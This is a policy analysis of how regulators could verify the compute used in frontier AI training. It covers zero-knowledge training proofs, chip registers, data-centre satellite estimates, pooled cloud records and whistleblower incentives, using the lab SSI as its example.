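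Existing zero-knowledge proof systems are still far from covering a frontier run. zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a model of the same size. A frontier run has perhaps a million steps, each on a much larger model and far more data.

Most proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while AI chips round their results as they go, so researchers convert the model to a simpler number format before proving anything. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, which is a serious defect for showing what happened in a particular training run.

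### A design for proving selected steps

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026) argue that this high overhead comes from how researchers have built proofs so far. In their design, the chips do the heavy arithmetic and the proof checks only samples of it.

Before the run, the lab writes a specification of one complete training step, including the model's architecture. It keeps this private but publishes a hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights:

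commitment = hash(hash of specification, hash tree of dataset, hash tree of starting weights)

The hash trees serve the same purpose here as in replay, but they cover individual layers of the model as well as batches of data.

During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. The lab publishes these hashes in a chain, so it can't later change one without changing every hash after it. Because the lab makes these hashes itself, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. A recorder on the links between machines therefore takes its own hashes of the traffic, and the declared training has to account for both sets.

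The auditor then signs the end of the chain and reveals which steps it chose at random. For each one, the lab reloads the weights, repeats the step on its own chips, and passes the intermediate numbers to a program that produces the proof. The auditor receives only the proof. The program first checks that the numbers match the published hashes, then checks samples of the arithmetic. For example, if one calculation multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the results, the committed answer has to be 23.

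Both kinds of sampling are needed to limit the computation a proof requires. Suppose a run has a million steps and proving a step in full takes 500,000 times as much computation as performing it. Proving just one step would then take half as much computation as the entire run. The proof therefore has to cover only a few randomly chosen steps and avoid repeating most of the arithmetic within each one.

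Peigné and colleagues distinguish three kinds of proof:

- A genesis proof, made at the start, ties the committed specification, data and starting weights to the physical cluster.
- Step proofs, made during the run, show that selected steps followed the specification.
- Ex-ante attestations show that the run continues to obey a rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on total operations.

The last kind would be the most useful to a regulator. For instance, SSI could commit to staying below 2 × 10^26 operations, and officials could check during the run that it was still under the limit, without waiting for a product or a technical paper.

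Liu and Sharma propose a cheaper alternative that combines fingerprints with occasional replay, so the verifier has to trust only some simple hashing steps instead of the whole training process. But their verifier needs the full starting state of the run. This reveals little if the lab starts from random weights. If it starts from an earlier model, as SSI might often do, the verifier would receive that model.

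### What would it cost, and when would it be ready?

Peigné and colleagues estimate the lab's extra costs for a $100 million training run on the scale of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last column applies their percentages to the $173 million run in the earlier example.

| Extra work for the lab | Share of training cost | For a $173 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | $2.8–14.2 million |
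| Computing the hashes | 0.5–1.5% | $0.9–2.6 million |
| Storing the latest weights | Under 0.1% | Under $0.2 million |
| Total | About 2–10% | About $3.5–17 million |

These figures exclude the overhead of producing the proofs, which made up most of the old estimate of 500,000 times, so comparing the two directly is misleading. The largest item also comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. In large runs that split the arithmetic within each layer between chips, the existing settings for making results repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

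Storage could also cost more than the table suggests. The estimate covers only the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. If a step takes eight seconds, 100 steps cover about 13 minutes, and an auditor couldn't check anything older. Keeping the weights from a million steps would take 810 petabytes, at about $16 million a month. It would be cheaper to save occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them, as with replay.

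They expect a proof of concept that labs could deploy within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips, but that estimate includes manufacturing the chips and installing them across whole clusters. A fair comparison would add to the 36 months the time needed to get the proofs from a first working system into routine use.

They also list thirteen open research and engineering problems. One they call central is working out exactly how the numbers in a training step should appear in the traffic between machines, so that the recorder's hashes match the lab's. Without a solution, the recorder can't be used to confirm the lab's account.

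Su and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, are more cautious and say that current proof systems are still costly and difficult to deploy for routine large-model training. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence with network taps by default and evaluating it in isolated facilities. Zero-knowledge proofs are "plan B", to use if they mature. This ordering seems right because, although Peigné and colleagues have a good argument that the old cost estimate reflected a wasteful way of building proofs, they have not yet measured how their own system performs at frontier scale.

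### Would SSI's training fit the proof?

The design of Peigné and colleagues suits a secretive lab in most respects. SSI could keep its architecture, data and weights private, and it wouldn't have to release anything. If the auditor owned the network recorder, Nvidia and Google would not have to vouch for the result. Another version, for existing clusters, relies on network cards to sign the records. It would be easier to install, but it would again require trusting a manufacturer, possibly Nvidia.

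The greater difficulty is that the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important at the frontier. They think each could be added without starting the design again.

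Nobody outside SSI knows whether it trains models in a standard way. Its founders set out to find a different route to superintelligence, so a specification for ordinary pre-training may not describe its training. Even an unusual method might be provable, since SSI could write its own specification. But someone would have to extend the proof system to handle new kinds of calculation, and an auditor would need assurance that the private specification counted every operation. If SSI changed its method partway through a run, as researchers often do, it would have to commit to a new specification and prove that the second part continued from the first.

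A model that never stops learning would be even harder to verify. A lab could perhaps prove a running total of its operations, but it would have to keep producing proofs for as long as anyone used the model.

A valid proof, like a successful replay, would confirm only one declared run, so officials would still need the accounts for the whole cluster. A regulator that wanted evidence from SSI before 2029 would do better to start with power readings, replay, and recorders on the cables, including the cables between racks. It could add proofs for standard pre-training if they become practical.

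## Cross-checks for computing that nobody declared

Suppose SSI declares one cluster. A regulator could replay the training, collect a valid signature from every chip in that cluster and record the traffic on every cable, and still learn nothing about a second cluster in another state. To find undeclared machines, the regulator needs evidence that the lab doesn't control, such as satellite images, records of chip sales, electricity connections and payments, and testimony from people who worked on the project.

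### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because it means watching fewer places. Fewer than 20 factories are essential to making AI chips, while about 500 data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, according to a 2023 estimate. Over 80% of data centres' electricity goes to non-AI computing, so inspectors who visited them all would mostly find nothing relevant.

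A register could list every AI chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it left the factory. Officials would then do a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found in declared clusters

Sales totals alone are too rough to reveal undeclared computing on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, chip makers had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by the time Epoch launched its public tracker of AI data centres. The 40,000 H100s in the 90-day example are 0.27% of that total. A 1% error in the total would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s, enough for three such runs at once. With serial numbers, officials could ask about particular missing chips.

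Congress is considering a narrower register. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of AI data-centre chips sent abroad. But it doesn't direct the department to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States, so it probably wouldn't help with SSI unless the lab's machines are overseas. Even for exported chips, the record would be optional. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the same gap in an earlier version, because the records could later help to verify a treaty. In November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has since backed a set of chip bills for that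 package, but doesn't list them.

Technology seems to be a smaller obstacle than politics. Nvidia's trade association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia also has software that gives operators a rough location for their Blackwell chips (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres (The Decoder, *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*).

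For TPUs, however, a government register would start as a copy of Google's own list. It would also have to include tenants. If SSI rents one of Google's chips for three months, officials couldn't learn about SSI from an entry that names only Google.

### What outsiders can find out about a data centre

Epoch AI searches for AI data centers and lists them in a tracker, which at launch covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. So roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity is probably at sites that aren't in the tracker.

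The researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that rows of cooling units usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where the researchers can count the fans. They then estimate the number of chips in two steps:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

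The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimated cooling capacity almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They believe 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

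For a building with an estimated 80,000 H100s, that range runs from about 57,000 to 112,000. The owner could declare 80,000 and keep another 32,000 in the same building, and the total would still fall within the range. At 34% utilisation, the extra chips would perform 10^26 operations in 108 days. The researchers also usually have to infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases, which adds to the error. Satellite images are therefore better for deciding where to send inspectors than for checking a declared number of chips.

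Smaller sites are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so the 40,000 in the example would need about 48 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing from its tracker. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, and if that continues for four years, the same run would need only about 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centres may still be enough for domestic regulation, since companies are less able to hide things than states are.

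Electricity companies can help because they know about large new connections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's operations from its electricity use, though they expect this to catch only large violations. Local permit records are another source, since backup diesel generators normally need a permit and the application gives their number and capacity.

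None of this identifies the tenant. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep these arrangements secret. When SSI was using Google's TPUs in 2025, nobody could have distinguished its training from Google's own by looking at the roof. A Senate bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would impose disclosure requirements on data centres. Congress could usefully add the names of major tenants to the required disclosures.

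Payments do identify customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run would cost about $58 million a month, and SSI's bank would have a record of where the money went. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, then comparing those reports with customs data on imported chips. They note that a buyer could hide behind shell companies. A lab that gave an investor shares in return for computing might make no payment.

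Company announcements vary in how much they reveal. Anthropic's October 2025 deal to expand its use of Google's chips covered up to 1 million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025). Officials could use even NVIDIA's vaguer promise of a tenfold increase for SSI as a check. If SSI had to declare its clusters, and the clusters it declared in July 2027 were no bigger than a year earlier, officials could ask whether the expansion was late or the declaration incomplete.

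### Runs divided among several providers

A lab could hide a large training run without a secret building by splitting it among several ordinary cloud companies or accounts. The parts could run one after another, or at the same time while exchanging updates. If three providers each host 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but none of them has a record of a run above 10^26.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that pooled records would probably reveal such a run. They make five assumptions:

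- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- Those companies can measure each job's operations, speed and network traffic.
- They check their customers' identities.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, if necessary with customer numbers instead of names.
- The lab wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Each provider would first flag a job as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeded a set limit. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the US threshold, so that the pool would include the parts of a divided run. For each customer, the pool would then add up flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran together and exchanged a lot of data. An official would investigate if the total exceeded the legal threshold, or if the combined speed was high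 enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

Disguising the jobs wouldn't help the lab much, because the lab can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training requires. Parts of a training run are harder to link when they run at the same time. Researchers have trained small models across separate groups of machines with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist expect even a thousandfold reduction to leave a detectable pattern at frontier scale. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, the groups would still exchange about 2 petabytes of updates, roughly 30 times the size of the training text. But they concede that their method would fail if a lab could train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end.

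They haven't tested the method on real records, and it would produce many false alarms. A job of 10^24 operations takes only about 400 H100s for 90 days, so the pool would include many companies that will never train a frontier model. SSI would probably trigger an investigation whether or not it had divided a run, because a large lab's ordinary experiments add up too. Flagging SSI would still be useful, because officials don't know whether it has ever used enough computing for a frontier run, and they would learn this from the pool.

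The more serious weakness is that the method totals each customer's computing separately, so a lab that rented through several companies would look like several customers unless the providers checked who ultimately owned each one. The pool would also exclude any lab that trained on its own machines, unless the rules treated that lab as a provider. A conflicted provider could leave a job out of its reports. To catch that, officials could compare the computing each provider reports with the chips a register shows it owns.

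A regulator, rather than the cloud companies, should hold the pooled records. If the companies exchanged them directly, Google would learn how much computing its AI rivals were buying. Biden's order would have given the government such reports only on foreign customers, so Congress would need to extend the reporting to American labs like SSI.

### When two conflicted witnesses agree

Google and Nvidia would each have records of SSI's computing, and both have reportedly invested in the lab. They also compete to sell AI chips. In *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, 卜 interprets Nvidia's investment partly as a way to secure a famous customer and put pressure on competitors. Agreement between the two rivals would not prove that they are telling the truth.

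A small calculation shows when that would be right. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that SSI carried out an undeclared run above the threshold. If it didn't, both companies will truthfully say so. If it did, each has a 20% chance of denying it. After one denial, the chance that the run took place is

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the companies decide independently whether to lie, both would deny a real run only 4% of the time, and a second denial lowers the probability that the run happened from 17% to about 4%. But if the same motive would make both lie, the probability stays at 17%.

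Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what officials ask. Suppose Google buys Nvidia systems and rents them to SSI. Google and Nvidia have opposing interests in the sale, just as a lab and its cloud provider do over a bill, so matching invoices are good evidence of how many chips Google received.

The two companies' agreement on the size of a run, however, is little better evidence than one company's word, because both could lose money if a regulator delayed SSI. They wouldn't have to conspire, since each could separately understate the size by assuming a low utilisation.

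A conflicted provider's admission that a customer crossed the threshold deserves more weight than its denial. If Nvidia reported that SSI had crossed it, the report would go against Nvidia's interests as an investor and supplier, so officials could take the report seriously without a second source. The same report from Google would be somewhat weaker evidence, because Google is also SSI's rival.

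Google's records of its TPUs and Nvidia's records of its own chips cover different machines, so officials would often need to add the two together rather than compare them. If SSI had split a run between the two kinds of chips, each company could truthfully say that its chips hadn't performed 10^26 operations, even if the whole run had.

Officials can learn more from both companies by asking for raw records of, for example, deliveries and hours of use before either knows what the other has said.

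### Employees who might talk

An employee could give officials information that the other sources lack, including which lab carried out a run, its size and its location. California's SB 53 gives some protection to people who do this. Its ban on retaliation has no revenue test, so it would cover SSI if the lab has started a run above the threshold. Only large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

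The ban protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who keeps the cluster running. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SSI probably has no duty to tell California about a new run, so an employee who revealed one wouldn't be exposing a violation. They would need reasonable cause to believe the run posed such a danger, which is hard to judge for someone who knows only that 40,000 chips are in use. If legislators required labs to declare their training runs, employees who report undeclared ones would also have a stronger claim to protection.

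Rewards for whistleblowers might help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and awards totaling $83 million. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a share of the penalties wouldn't work for SSI, and the state would have to pay a fixed reward instead.

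SSI's small size is a bigger problem. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small among the ways to avoid whistleblowers. In July 2026, 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). SSI is small by choice. Its co-founder Daniel Levy said that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer", as Dina reported ("cracked" is slang for highly skilled).

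Suppose everyone who knows about a hidden run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, at least one report is almost certain. If 33 know, the chance is 49%, and if five know, it is below 10%. Silence from SSI's staff would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had happened. An anonymous source in a group of five would also soon be identified.

Data centre technicians, contractors and chip installers might also notice an undeclared cluster, even if they didn't know what it was for. Most of them work for companies other than the lab, so a whistleblower law would have to protect them as well as the lab's own staff.

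Officials could also question employees regularly, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, instead of waiting for one to come forward. This would suit a small lab, since one official could interview 33 people for an hour each in less than a week. Because the official would interview everyone, an employee who revealed something would be harder to identify.
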